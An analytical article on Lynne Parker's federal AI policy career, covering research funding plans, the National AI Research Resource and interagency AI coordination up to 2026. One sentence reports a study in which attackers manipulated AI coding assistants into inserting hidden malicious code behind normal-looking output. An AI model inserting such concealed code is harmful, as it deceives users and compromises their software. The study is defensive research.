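# Lynne Parker on US national AI strategy and federal AI coordination

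## Parker's career and the White House offices she worked in

Lynne Parker is an American roboticist from the University of Tennessee who worked on federal artificial intelligence (AI) policy under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden, and again under Trump until August 2025. She co-led the first national plan for AI research, in 2016. In 2021 she became the founding director of the White House's National AI Initiative Office, and in 2025 she was second-in-command of the White House science office. Throughout, she publicly argued for federal investment in AI research, central coordination of AI across government agencies, and rules that earn the public's trust without hampering innovation.

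Parker grew up in Knoxville and earned her doctorate in computer science from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1994. Her dissertation described ALLIANCE, a method for getting different kinds of robots to cooperate without a central controller. According to NIST's *Lynne Parker Biography*, an official profile from her first years at the White House, hers was the world's first doctoral dissertation on multi-robot systems. She spent eleven years, in two stints, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a federal research centre near Knoxville, and joined the University of Tennessee faculty in 2002.

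### Federal posts, 2015 to 2022

Parker's federal career began at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research in computing. In 2015 and 2016 she directed its Division of Information and Intelligent Systems, where she managed a "multi-million-dollar AI research portfolio", according to *Lynne E. Parker, Ph.D*, a biography from the East Tennessee Economic Council (ETEC). Programme officers at NSF recommend which proposals to fund, and the division director accepts or rejects their recommendations. None of her later posts gave her such a direct say over research money. While at NSF, she also helped lead the 2016 research strategic plan, which set priorities for federally funded AI research.

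She then went back to Tennessee, where she served as interim dean of engineering. In August 2018 she joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) as assistant director for AI. Congress created OSTP in 1976 to give the president "scientific and technological analysis and judgment", in the words of the founding law (quoted in Blevins 2023, *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)*, Congressional Research Service). According to the American Institute of Physics profile *Office of Science and Technology Policy*, the office also helps draw up budgets and priorities for the science agencies and runs the National Science and Technology Council, the committees through which those agencies coordinate their policies.

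The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) works mostly by persuasion. Congress appropriates research money, and the agencies spend it. The Office of Management and Budget assembles the president's budget request, and regulators write any rules that bind private companies. An assistant director at OSTP can draft, advise and convene at each stage, but cannot order an agency to fund a project or drop a rule. Crediting or blaming Parker for a federal decision therefore requires knowing which other office made it.

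In February 2019, six months after Parker arrived, President Trump signed Executive Order 13859, which set up the American AI Initiative, the federal AI programme of his first term. The White House later wrote in *President Donald J. Trump Launches PCAST to Restore American Leadership* (2025) that the initiative "prioritized research, strategic investments, and workforce development". Parker became one of its public advocates. In June 2020 she published a short article about it, with "the U.S. strategy for leadership in artificial intelligence" in its title, on the policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries.

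By then Michael Kratsios was the US chief technology officer, a post President Obama had created in 2009, and Parker rose to be deputy chief technology officer, a more senior role but still an advisory one. In January 2021, in the last weeks of Trump's term, the National AI Initiative Office opened under a law Congress had passed in 2020. Its task was to coordinate federal AI activity, and Parker was its first director. She kept both titles when Joe Biden took office. She also co-chaired the task force that planned the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a proposed shared pool of computing power, data and tools for researchers outside the largest companies and best-funded institutions. The task force could design and recommend the resource, but funding it at scale was up to Congress.

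Parker stayed on at the White House after the change of president. During her four years at OSTP she was a professor on loan from her university, not a campaign loyalist. McKenzie (2024), in *Trump Names Nominees for OSTP and DOD R&D*, notes that she held her two White House posts "through the first half of the Biden administration". Her staying on suggests that both administrations found her useful and that the work was not yet partisan. It does not show that the two had the same policy, or that she agreed equally with both.

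### Tennessee, 2022 to 2024

Parker announced her resignation in August 2022. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, put her public service at six years, which is correct only if her time at NSF is included. She returned to Knoxville as an associate vice chancellor of the university and founding director of the AI Tennessee Initiative, a programme meant to make the university and the state leaders in what its backers call the data-intensive knowledge economy. The governor appointed her to the state's AI Advisory Council. She was also an adjunct senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, according to CNAS's *Dr. Lynne E. Parker*.

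None of these roles came with federal authority, but they left her free to speak for herself, which makes this period more useful for understanding her views than the modest titles suggest. By December 2024 she had retired from the university, according to *Dr. Lynne Parker returning to White House* on the local news site KnoxTNToday.

### The return to OSTP in 2025

That month President-elect Trump picked her to be executive director of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) and counselor to the director of OSTP. Axios' *Trump names picks for key science and AI posts* (2024) reported her selection alongside that of Kratsios, her former superior, to run OSTP. By the time she started, in January 2025, she also had a more senior title, principal deputy director of OSTP. The federal personnel office's register of senior positions, which OpenSanctions reproduces,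 lists all three titles in a single entry.

As principal deputy, Parker ranked second to Kratsios, whom the Senate confirmed as director on 25 March 2025. He still held the post in July 2026, when the House Science Committee (2026) prepared to question him on the science budget. The limits of OSTP's power had not changed since Parker's first spell there. In April 2025 OMB issued two revised policies, one on how agencies use AI and one on how they buy it. Parker spoke for the policies in public, but OSTP's role was to coordinate with OMB. The White House (2025) announcement said OMB had worked "in coordination with" Kratsios and OSTP.

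Parker's job as executive director of PCAST must have carried less power than its title suggests. PCAST is a panel of mostly outside experts who advise the president on science and technology. Presidents have had similar committees since Franklin Roosevelt created one in 1933, according to a White House account repeated in Fortune's *Trump appoints Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council* (2026). Trump re-established the council by Executive Order 14177 on 23 January 2025 (Federal Register, *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology*, 2025). The order allows up to 24 members, including two White House officials who chair the council jointly: the president's science adviser (Kratsios) and the special adviser for AI and crypto (then David Sacks). The other members, apart from a chief technology officer whom Kratsios may add, must come from outside the federal government.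 They serve without pay and can only answer requests from the president, gather ideas from universities, companies and state governments, and offer advice. The order does not mention an executive director, who by custom runs the council's work.

Parker had very little to run during her tenure because PCAST had no outside members. Without them, it could not have held a meeting of the kind Trump's order describes, with independent experts advising the president. Trump named the first 13 members on 25 March 2026, seven months after she had left. Biden moved faster, re-establishing PCAST in January 2021 and announcing its members the same year. Under Trump's order the council expires after two years unless he extends it, and it had no outside members for fourteen of those twenty-four months.

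PCAST's eventual membership also reveals little about Parker, because it is not publicly known whether she had any part in drawing up the list. Taylor (2026), in *White House Announces PCAST Members*, found that almost all of the 13 members were current or former chief executives of technology companies and that only one, the physicist John Martinis, was a university scientist. In Trump's first term, eight of the 15 people who served had been university scientists. A career academic like Parker might have been expected to want a different balance. Her PCAST title is best read as a sign of her standing within the administration, and is poor evidence that she influenced any advice the council gave.

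### Departure in August 2025

Parker left government in August 2025, though some online reference pages still list her as in office. She announced her departure on LinkedIn. MeriTalk reports that she did so on a Monday evening, but ExecutiveGov's *OSTP Principal Deputy Director Lynne Parker Announces Retirement* says Tuesday. The index of stories on FedScoop's *Dean Ball* page also says Tuesday, and dates the site's report to 12 August. The AI Action Plan, the administration's main policy document on AI, had come out less than three weeks earlier, on 23 July, according to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies.

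In her post, Parker wrote that she had come back in January with one goal, to help OSTP "hit the ground running", and that with this done she was "returning to retirement in my beloved Tennessee". She listed achievements from her seven months, including national initiatives in AI innovation and education, faster progress on drones, and the administration's push for what it calls "gold standard" science. These are her own claims for the office as a whole, and the post does not specify her part in them. Dean Ball, an OSTP adviser who had played a large role in developing the Action Plan, announced his departure the same week and returned to a think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation. Nothing Parker wrote suggests a falling-out, though a farewell note would be unlikely to mention one. A short stay also fits the purpose she gave for returning.

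She has had little public activity since then. An October 2025 biography from the East Tennessee Economic Council describes her as a "Former White House AI Policy Leader" and mentions an alumni honour from the University of Tennessee that year. It lists no new employer or government role.

### Statements made in office and outside it

Parker spent most of the past decade moving between jobs in which she spoke for a president and jobs in which she spoke for herself, so her remarks vary in how much they reveal about her own views. OMB reviews senior officials' planned testimony to Congress and checks it against the president's programme, and their articles, speeches and press quotations normally go through some separate clearance.

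In the April 2025 announcement, for example, Parker said the revised policies would "remove unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions". In the next paragraph Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed slow adoption of AI on "unnecessary bureaucracy". The two officials worked in different offices, and they were more likely using a common message than choosing the same adjective by chance. Parker may have fully agreed with that message, but her quotation would probably have been much the same if she had only partly agreed.

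Such statements are still evidence of what she was willing to defend in public, since she accepted the job and put her name to them. They don't show which parts of a policy she had pressed for, which she had argued against and lost, and which she never cared about. Silence is even weaker evidence, since an official who dislikes a policy will rarely complain about it on the record.

| Period | Her main position | For whom she spoke |
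|---|---|---|
| 2015–16 | NSF division director | Obama administration |
| 2017 to mid-2018 | University of Tennessee | Herself |
| August 2018 to January 2021 | OSTP assistant director for AI, later deputy chief technology officer | First Trump administration |
| January 2021 to August 2022 | Deputy chief technology officer and director of the National AI Initiative Office | Biden administration |
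| Late 2022 to January 2025 | AI Tennessee Initiative, then retirement | Herself |
| January to August 2025 | OSTP principal deputy director and PCAST executive director | Second Trump administration |
| Since August 2025 | Retirement | Herself |

Parker's statements outside government are better, though imperfect, evidence of her own opinions. As head of a university AI programme, she had a professional interest in federal research money, and a former official who may want to serve again has reasons to be tactful. We can most safely attribute to her the views she expressed under presidents of both parties and repeated when no one had to approve the text.

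Parker was on loan to OSTP from 2018 to 2022, so biographies from those years describe her as both a Tennessee professor and a White House official. An article from that period, such as her 2020 piece on the American AI Initiative, can look like independent academic comment when it is not, so its date is a more reliable guide than her affiliation. Her OECD author page, *Lynne Parker*, carries a notice that the opinions are "solely those of the authors". The notice protects the OECD from being held to its contributors' views, but it does not make a serving official's account of her own administration's programme a private opinion.

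## Her case for federal spending on AI research, computing and skills

Of Parker's three positions, her case for federal research money has the longest written record. She made it in office under Obama, Trump and Biden, and returned to parts of it between government jobs, so it is about as clearly her own view as any she has expressed. She was also a university professor for most of that time, and universities receive much of the money, which is a reason to check her argument but not to dismiss it.

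Parker argues that companies will pay for research that leads to a product, but have much less reason to pay for basic findings that their rivals can also use, or for work that may take decades to pay off. The task force she co-chaired in 2016 wrote in the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016) that it expected some important areas of AI to suffer from "the typical underinvestment problem surrounding public goods". Deep learning, the technique behind today's leading AI systems, is the best example supporting her argument. Its foundations go back to the 1960s, and it took more than 30 years to pay off. deBlanc-Knowles and Pan (2026), in *AI innovation*, an issue brief for the Atlantic Council think tank, trace the technique to federally funded university labs.

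Parker also based her case on the need for skilled people. In August 2022, as she was leaving the White House, she told Federal News Network that "the key determinant to global competitiveness comes back to our people". Universities train most of the AI researchers that companies hire, and they will struggle to teach modern AI without modern computers, so she treated research grants, computing and training as parts of one problem. She praised the National AI Research Institutes, which NSF set up with other agencies and companies such as Google and Intel, for bringing together students and experts from many fields. By then the institutes accounted for $360 million of investment and covered 40 states.

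### The research strategic plan

Parker co-chaired the task force in 2016 with Jason Matheny, who ran the research agency that serves the US intelligence services. A White House subcommittee ordered the plan in June, and the government published it in October. The task force drew on agency suggestions, public meetings, public comments and data that OMB collected on existing research. Parker described the work in a 2018 *AI Magazine* article, *Creation of the National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*.

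The task force's instructions were to concentrate on areas where industry was unlikely to invest. It assumed that company spending on AI would keep growing but would still miss two kinds of work: long-term research, and uses of AI with no consumer market, such as public health, criminal justice and environmental protection. From this it arrived at seven strategies:

1. Make long-term investments in AI research.
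2. Develop effective ways for people and AI systems to work together.
3. Understand and address the ethical, legal and social implications of AI.
4. Ensure that AI systems are safe and secure.
5. Develop shared public datasets and environments for training and testing AI.
6. Measure and evaluate AI with standards and benchmarks.
7. Better understand what AI research workforce the country needs.

The rule for choosing priorities was sensible, but the seven priorities it produced are so broad that an agency could justify almost any AI project under one of them. The task force did not rank the priorities or attach a budget to any of them, and it left each agency to set its own research agenda.

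The rule also depends on guessing what companies will neglect. The 2016 text called for research on general-purpose AI, systems with the flexibility of human intelligence across many subjects. Companies have since made that their main goal and spent far more on it than the government. In his covering letter to the first update, the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019), Michael Kratsios wrote that private investment was growing so quickly that the government had to "continually reevaluate its priorities" to avoid duplicating it.

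Parker also worked on that update. By then she was at OSTP, where she co-chaired the subcommittee responsible for the plan and was on the writing team. Nearly 50 organisations and individuals sent comments, and none asked the government to drop any of the strategies. The team kept the 2016 text almost unchanged, put new material in boxes above it, and added an eighth strategy on partnerships with companies and universities.

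The Biden administration's version, the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update*, kept all eight strategies and added a ninth, on international collaboration. It also put more weight on managing AI's risks, changing the first strategy to long-term investment in "fundamental and responsible AI research". Parker had left nine months before it came out and is not listed as a chair or writer. She may have contributed to the early work, since Federal News Network reported in August 2022 that an update was due by the end of that year.

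Three administrations kept the same seven headings. This is good evidence that they agreed on what the federal government should study, although headings this broad are easy to agree on.

In April 2025, when Parker was second-in-command at OSTP, the office asked for public comment on a new version of the National AI R&D Strategic Plan. The AI Action Plan described it as forthcoming that July, and the administration does not appear to have published it since. The 2020 law that created the National AI Initiative Office requires an update every three years, so one was due by May 2026.

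The plans have not brought steady growth in funding, which Congress controls. In 2015 the government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI-related research. deBlanc-Knowles and Pan put recent spending at around $3.3 billion a year, and it has barely changed in four years. The two totals may not count the same things. They endorse the National Security Commission on AI's call for Congress to double non-defence AI research funding every year until it reaches $32 billion.

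### The National AI Research Resource

The plan's fifth strategy, on shared data and facilities, led to the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), the project most closely associated with Parker. She told Federal News Network that AI research was "accessible only by a limited few researchers", usually those at large technology companies, rich universities or national laboratories. Everyone else lacked the computing power and data. She saw the NAIRR as the remedy and described its value as "democratizing access".

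Congress ordered a study of the idea in the 2020 law. NSF and OSTP launched a task force in June 2021, with 12 members drawn equally from government, universities and private organisations. Parker co-chaired it from July 2021 until she left government in August 2022, and it released its interim report during that time. Tess deBlanc-Knowles, an adviser at the National AI Initiative Office, then replaced her. DeBlanc-Knowles is also the lead author of the Atlantic Council brief, so she is not a neutral judge of the project. The NAIRR Task Force published its final report, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem*, in January 2023.

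The task force proposed that universities, federal laboratories and cloud companies supply computing, data and software through a single website, rather than that the government build one giant computer. One agency would house the project, a committee of agencies would set its direction, and an independent organisation would run it from day to day. Researchers would apply for credits and use them on whichever machines suited their work. Staff would decide small requests, worth roughly $1,000 of computing, within two weeks, while expert panels would review larger ones every quarter. Sensitive data, such as health records, would sit in a separate secure zone.

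All this would cost about $2.6 billion over six years. Most of it, $2.25 billion, would pay for the computing, data and other resources, invested in rounds of $750 million every two years because the hardware ages quickly. At first, the system would give 50,000 researchers and students 1,000 hours each on a machine with four graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips commonly used to train AI. Alternatively, it could serve half as many people and let up to 40 teams a year work on problems the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. Capacity would triple by about the end of the second year.

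NSF opened a much smaller version of NAIRR as a pilot in January 2024, using existing federal machines and donations from companies. According to deBlanc-Knowles and Pan, the project was receiving about $30 million a year as of fiscal year 2026. That is roughly 7% of the task force's recommended budget, which works out at about $430 million a year.

The pilot was due to expire in January 2026. Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* (2026) reports that NSF is now making it a permanent part of its research infrastructure. In September 2026 the agency announced an operations centre, which supercomputing centres in San Diego and Texas will run. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the award is $35 million over five years. That is $7 million a year, whereas the task force had estimated $55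 million to $65 million a year for similar work. MeriTalk reports that a bipartisan group of senators reintroduced a bill in 2026 to establish NAIRR in law.

The project's stated purpose has also changed. One of the task force's four goals was to increase the diversity of people in AI research, and Parker spoke in 2022 of enabling "the full and diverse talent of the nation". The goals that Bruch lists for 2026 include training the workforce and making AI more secure and trustworthy, but not diversity. Government Executive reports that from April 2025 NSF cancelled grants for other research that the Department of Government Efficiency considered too focused on diversity, including some on detecting deepfakes and other AI topics. Parker was at OSTP when the cancellations began. It is not publicly known whether she objected.

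### Public computing and the leading companies

Critics of NAIRR can point out that its computing capacity is tiny beside that of the leading companies. CSET's *The NAIRR Pilot*, a 2024 analysis from a Georgetown University research centre, estimated the pilot's initial capacity as equal to about 5,000 H100s, then Nvidia's leading AI chip. Meta and Microsoft had reportedly bought more than 150,000 each. Nearly 88 percent of the pilot's capacity was on a single supercomputer, Summit, which was due to close that October. Without Summit, the pilot had the equivalent of around 600 H100s. If a single project had received all the computing time set aside for AI projects, it could have trained a model like GPT-3.5 once, but not GPT-4.

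The pilot has added machines since then, but the companies have expanded much faster. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from a research group that tracks AI trends, reports that the largest cloud companies' capital spending had quadrupled since GPT-4's release in 2023. AI capital spending is now approaching $1 trillion, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. The task force's full six-year budget of $2.6 billion would be about a quarter of one percent of that. Kothari, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Building the AI-Forward Research University* that the largest academic computing commitment in US history, $457 million over ten years for a facility in Texas, is roughly what one big cloud company spends in a few weeks.

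Parker's side can reply that NAIRR is meant to let more people do research that companies have little reason to do, not to match the companies. Much of that research needs only a modest amount of computing. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes several such projects. Researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette used NAIRR to test whether an attacker could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code while their output looked normal, and found that the risk was real. A Cornell team built a simulated world in which AI systems tie and untie knots, and found that the systems did worse as the knots became more complex. These examples show what the pilot made possible, but NSF picked them to celebrate an anniversary, so they don't show what a typical project achieved.

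The reply is partly convincing. Academics who have any access to AI chips typically have between one and eight, according to a Stanford report that deBlanc-Knowles and Pan cite, so a few hundred more could greatly expand what a small group can attempt. The reply is weaker for questions that arise only in the largest models, which outside researchers can study only on the companies' terms. The more serious problem is how few people NAIRR reaches. Bruch counts about 900 research teams and educators in the pilot's first two and a half years, and NSF had counted 6,000 students by the two-year mark. The task force planned for 50,000 users at the start. At its present size, NAIRR falls well short of Parker's aim of opening up the field, regardless of how much the companies spend.

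### Her advice to the National Science Board

In May 2024 Parker spoke to the National Science Board, which oversees NSF. She was running the AI Tennessee Initiative and was not speaking for any administration. In her slides, *Considerations for Policymakers* (Parker, 2024), she made three recommendations, none of which was simply to spend more.

She first proposed that policymakers and AI researchers work more closely together. Policymakers would set measurable goals, turn each into specific research questions, and then draw up a roadmap connecting the two.

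As an illustration (not Parker's, and with invented numbers), suppose the goal is for AI tools that read breast scans to work as well in rural clinics as in city hospitals. Officials could make this measurable by requiring that a tool's rate of missed cancers be no more than two percentage points higher in rural clinics. Researchers would first have to work out how to measure that rate. If the tool misses about 10 percent of cancers, they need around 860 confirmed cancers to estimate the rural rate to within two points. If five in every 1,000 scans show cancer, that means more than 170,000 scans. No rural clinic has that many, so the roadmap must begin with a shared dataset from many clinics, a need that a vague goal such as "fair medical AI" would not have revealed. Researchers need that dataset before they can find out whether older scanners or different patients cause the errors, and try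 to correct them.

This advice addresses a weakness in the plans Parker had helped write, which set out broad research areas but no way to tell when a policy goal had been met.

Her second recommendation was to spread AI work across the country, which she said "requires active intervention". She cited a Brookings Institution finding that ten metropolitan areas accounted for more than 60 percent of job postings in generative AI. Tennessee and her own programme stood to gain from such a policy. The federal government has since moved in this direction. A current grant notice, NSF's *U.S. National Science Foundation State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs* (2026), offers an expected $100 million for regional centres, almost three times the value of the NAIRR operations award. It is too early to tell whether the hubs will shift jobs as well as computing.

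The third was about skills. One slide reads "Everyone must become AI literate". She cited a Senate bill, the Technology Workforce Framework Act of 2024, as a starting point. The bill would set out the knowledge and abilities that AI jobs require, as an existing federal framework does for cybersecurity.

### Jobs and language models

Parker called for AI literacy because she believed, in 2023 and 2024, that AI would disrupt work and that people who could use it would thrive. In a January 2023 collection of expert comments on The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, she argued that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, were opening up creative and knowledge work to almost anyone. A beginner could now produce illustrations or computer code of a quality that once required an expert. But she worried that people would lose skills they still needed,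 especially writing.

Employment studies from 2026 support the first part of her view better than the second. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. The American result fits Parker's view poorly, because young people in those jobs are probably more comfortable with AI than most workers. But the researchers grouped people by occupation and age, not by how well they used AI, so she could still be right that people who use AI well will do better than others in the same job.

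## Her case for a central office to coordinate AI across federal agencies

Parker's second position follows from how the federal government is organised. Dozens of agencies fund, buy, use or regulate AI, each with its own mission and budget. By 2023 they were using it to process paperwork, answer the public's questions through chatbots, detect cyberattacks, predict the paths of hurricanes, map forests and schedule repairs. Because no department is in charge of all this, two agencies can buy similar tools and check them for risks in different ways, or unknowingly pay for overlapping research.

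### The bodies Congress created in 2020

Congress responded with the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which took effect on 1 January 2021. The law, which appears in the U.S. Code as *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative*, provides for a White House office, a committee of agencies and a committee of outside advisers. None of the three can order an agency to act, which only Congress, the president or OMB can do.

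The National AI Initiative Office, which Parker directed, is part of OSTP. When it opened, FedScoop reported that it would implement a national AI strategy, but its legal duties are more modest: supporting the two committees, serving as the government's point of contact on AI, consulting the public and spreading good practice among agencies. The law requires "sufficient staff" but sets no number, and some staff are expected to come on loan from the agencies the office is trying to coordinate.

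The interagency committee has slightly more influence. The director of OSTP chairs it jointly with an official who changes every year and comes from the Commerce Department, the Energy Department or NSF. The committee writes the research strategic plan, reports to Congress and proposes a joint AI budget to OMB. An agency that ignored the committee could in theory get less money for AI in the president's budget request. But OMB can reject the committee's proposal, and even if OMB accepts it, Congress can reject the president's request.

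The outside committee can only make recommendations. The Commerce Department set it up to advise the president and federal agencies, according to ITPro's *Commerce Department creates an artificial intelligence committee*. In November 2021, Parker's office was still reviewing nominations for the committee's first members, according to ASME's *Director of the National AI Initiative Office Shares the Administration's AI Priorities*.

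That same month, Parker described the initiative's three main goals at a Fortune conference (Reilly, 2021, *White House A.I. director says U.S. should model Europe's...*). They were to fund the research behind the next decade's advances, lead the world in developing and using trustworthy AI, and help people learn the skills for jobs that involve AI. These match the first three purposes in the law, but she left out the fourth, coordinating AI research among civilian agencies, the military and the intelligence services. She may have seen coordination as a means to the other three, since it was her office's daily work.

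Her second goal explicitly included the government's own use of AI, where she later argued that the 2020 law had left a gap.

### Her proposal to the Senate

On 16 May 2023, the year after she left the White House, Parker testified to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. She said there was an acute need for a central coordinating body because agencies' missions vary so much, according to FedScoop's *Lynne Parker proposes council to oversee and coordinate govt use of AI*. "We're suffering right now from a lack of leadership and prioritization," she told the senators.

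Parker's written statement, *Testimony of Lynne E. Parker* (2023), argues that federal agencies need a single coordinator because they vary so much. A program that affects who receives a public service raises many more questions about civil rights than one that forecasts hurricanes. A single set of rules would either be strict enough to hold back the forecasting program or loose enough to let the other do harm. Agencies therefore need a common way to judge how risky each use is, with stricter oversight for the riskier ones. She wanted Congress to require them all to start with the risk management framework that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had published that January.

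Parker also pointed out that nobody had the job of writing the government-wide guidance, keeping it up to date and helping agencies follow it. The law had tasked her old office with coordinating research, education and training. A centre at the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, helped agencies adopt AI. Neither was responsible for leading agencies in how they used and governed AI.

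She proposed that every agency appoint a chief AI officer, and that these officers form a council led jointly by OMB and her old office, the National AI Initiative Office. OMB would contribute its oversight of agencies' budgets, purchasing and performance, and the Initiative Office its technical knowledge and contacts. The council would review the lists of AI uses that agencies must publish to find dozens of common processes that AI could improve, so that agencies could share solutions.

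Parker had founded the office whose role she wanted to expand, so she was not a neutral judge of its merits. But she proposed less central control than the phrase "central coordinating body" suggests, because agencies would write their own AI strategies and agency officials would make up most of the council.

The committee's chairman, Senator Gary Peters, told FedScoop that the idea was "something we've got to look at", but that Congress should take its time. President Biden moved faster. In an October 2023 executive order, he directed agencies to appoint chief AI officers and OMB to lead a council of them, with the director of OSTP as vice-chair. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but OMB's revised policy that April kept both the officers and the council. The council's survival shows that an arrangement very close to Parker's proposal was acceptable to both parties, but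 it is not independent confirmation that she was right, because she was second-in-command at OSTP by then.

### The Stanford study of December 2022

Five months before the hearing, Stanford researchers Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho had measured how well agencies were following existing AI rules. Their paper, Stanford HAI's *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022), covers the 2019 order that set up the American AI Initiative, a December 2020 order on the government's own use of AI, and the AI in Government Act of 2020. The researchers listed what each required and looked for public evidence that the responsible agency had done it.

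The researchers could confirm compliance with fewer than 40 percent of the requirements. Of the agencies they examined, 88 percent had not published a plan setting out their legal powers to regulate AI, and roughly half or more had not filed a list of their AI uses. Because the researchers relied on public evidence, they would have missed any work that agencies did not publish. This limitation matters less for the lists, whose purpose was largely to make AI uses public.

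Most of these requirements came due while Parker was at the White House, and for much of that time she ran the office that Congress had created to coordinate AI. She can fairly reply that the law gave that office no power to enforce the requirements. Her written testimony does not mention the study, though Ho testified at the same hearing. She did report progress, noting that twenty departments and agencies had listed their AI uses by 10 May 2023.

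### Too little authority, or too little money and staff

The Stanford researchers blamed both a lack of senior leadership and a shortage of resources. Parker's case is stronger if agencies fell behind because nobody was in charge, since a council headed by OMB is a good remedy for that. If the cause was a shortage of people who understood AI, a council would add to those people's work by requiring more meetings and reports.

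The study's figures allow a rough comparison of the two explanations. Up to half of the agencies filed a list of AI uses, but only about one in eight published a regulatory plan. If a shortage of staff were the whole problem, agencies should have done about equally badly on tasks of similar size. A council of the agencies' chief information officers actively coordinated the lists and issued instructions for compiling them, so the gap suggests that coordination helps. The evidence is weak, though, because the two tasks applied to partly different agencies, and an agency that regulates little involving AI may have seen no point in publishing a plan.

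It also doesn't show that the coordinator needs more power. OMB, which had asked for the regulatory plans, has far more authority than the information officers' council, but it was also late with its own work. Congress told it in 2020 to write guidance on how agencies should use AI, and when Parker testified it had only just announced that it would publish a draft. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the guidance came out in 2024 and required agencies to assess risks and add safeguards for high-impact systems. OMB already had the authority to issue such guidance in 2021, so the delay must have come from a shortage of staff or from other work that it considered more urgent.

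Parker seems to have understood this. Four of her ten recommendations to the Senate were entirely about money or skilled people: a fund for AI projects in each agency's budget, an official job category for AI specialists, a national description of AI skills, and funding for the NAIRR. In two others, she asked for adequate resources for OMB's guidance and the chief AI officers. Her full proposal is stronger than the call for a council that made the headline.

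Biden's 2023 order set up the council and also introduced a "hiring surge" for people with AI skills, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*. Because the government tried both remedies at once, any improvement since then could have come from either, and it cannot show which explanation was right.

### The case for leaving it to expert agencies

Some officials would give the lead to the agencies that know each field, because they have expertise that a small White House office lacks, such as car safety testers' knowledge of how cars fail. Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office and helps lead President Trump's AI task force, suggested to Axios in October 2026 that the government may end up dividing AI regulation among agencies. He said it was too early to know what the task force would recommend (Curi, 2026, *Inside Trump's new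 AI playbook*).

John Hamre, president of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues the opposite. In CSIS's *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025), he said that AI "just cuts across everything", so no single department can design the government's policy and the president's office has to do it. He was introducing Kratsios and had every reason to be generous about OSTP. His argument shows that someone must set the overall policy, but not that the same people should decide whether a particular medical device or car is safe.

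Parker's proposal is compatible with much of the expert-agency view. Her council was to coordinate agencies' own use of AI, while Kupor was talking about how agencies regulate everyone else. Her argument is convincing for agencies as users of AI. Many of their questions are the same everywhere, such as how to assess a chatbot or what to call an AI job when hiring, and it is wasteful for each agency to answer them separately. Her argument has little bearing on regulation, where the questions depend much more on the agency's field.

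### The task force and the testing centre in 2026

The law still provides for the National AI Initiative Office, and the initiative it serves runs until the start of 2031. It is unclear how many staff the office has now. In October 2026 Trump chose a new body to coordinate the government's AI work.

Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead what he calls the Super Intelligence Force. The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that its members include Kupor, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to Carter (2026) in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. The group reports to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and has 120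 days to do its work.

Parker wanted a permanent council, created by Congress and made up mainly of agencies' AI specialists, whereas the task force is temporary and consists largely of senior political appointees. It has much better access to the president than her office ever had, and its members could probably get an agency to act with a phone call. But they disagree with each other. Bessent and Wiles have encouraged some government oversight of new models, Curi reports, while Michael is wary of anything that might slow development. Putting them in one group makes a common policy possible, but someone still has to choose between their views.

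The administration has also brought the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), closer to the White House. CAISSI evaluates advanced models for safety and capabilities. About six months before the task force started work, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported this, citing the news site The Information. A White House official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Parker had described that kind of problem, but the official was defending a change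 that gave the White House more control.

Critics fear that the centre's staff will lose their independence and that the administration could change or suppress findings that AI companies dislike. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, cites two unnamed former officials who say the White House recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. The centre has already stopped publishing its evaluations. Congress began asking why in August, after Lutnick had invited the White House officials in but before the reported October move, so the timing does not show whether the critics are right.

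Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money, both of which it needs. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. It lost one director within days of his appointment in April, and his replacement resigned a few months later. Since then the head of its parent institute has run it as acting director. Changing whom the centre reports to would not fix these problems unless it also came with funding and a permanent director.

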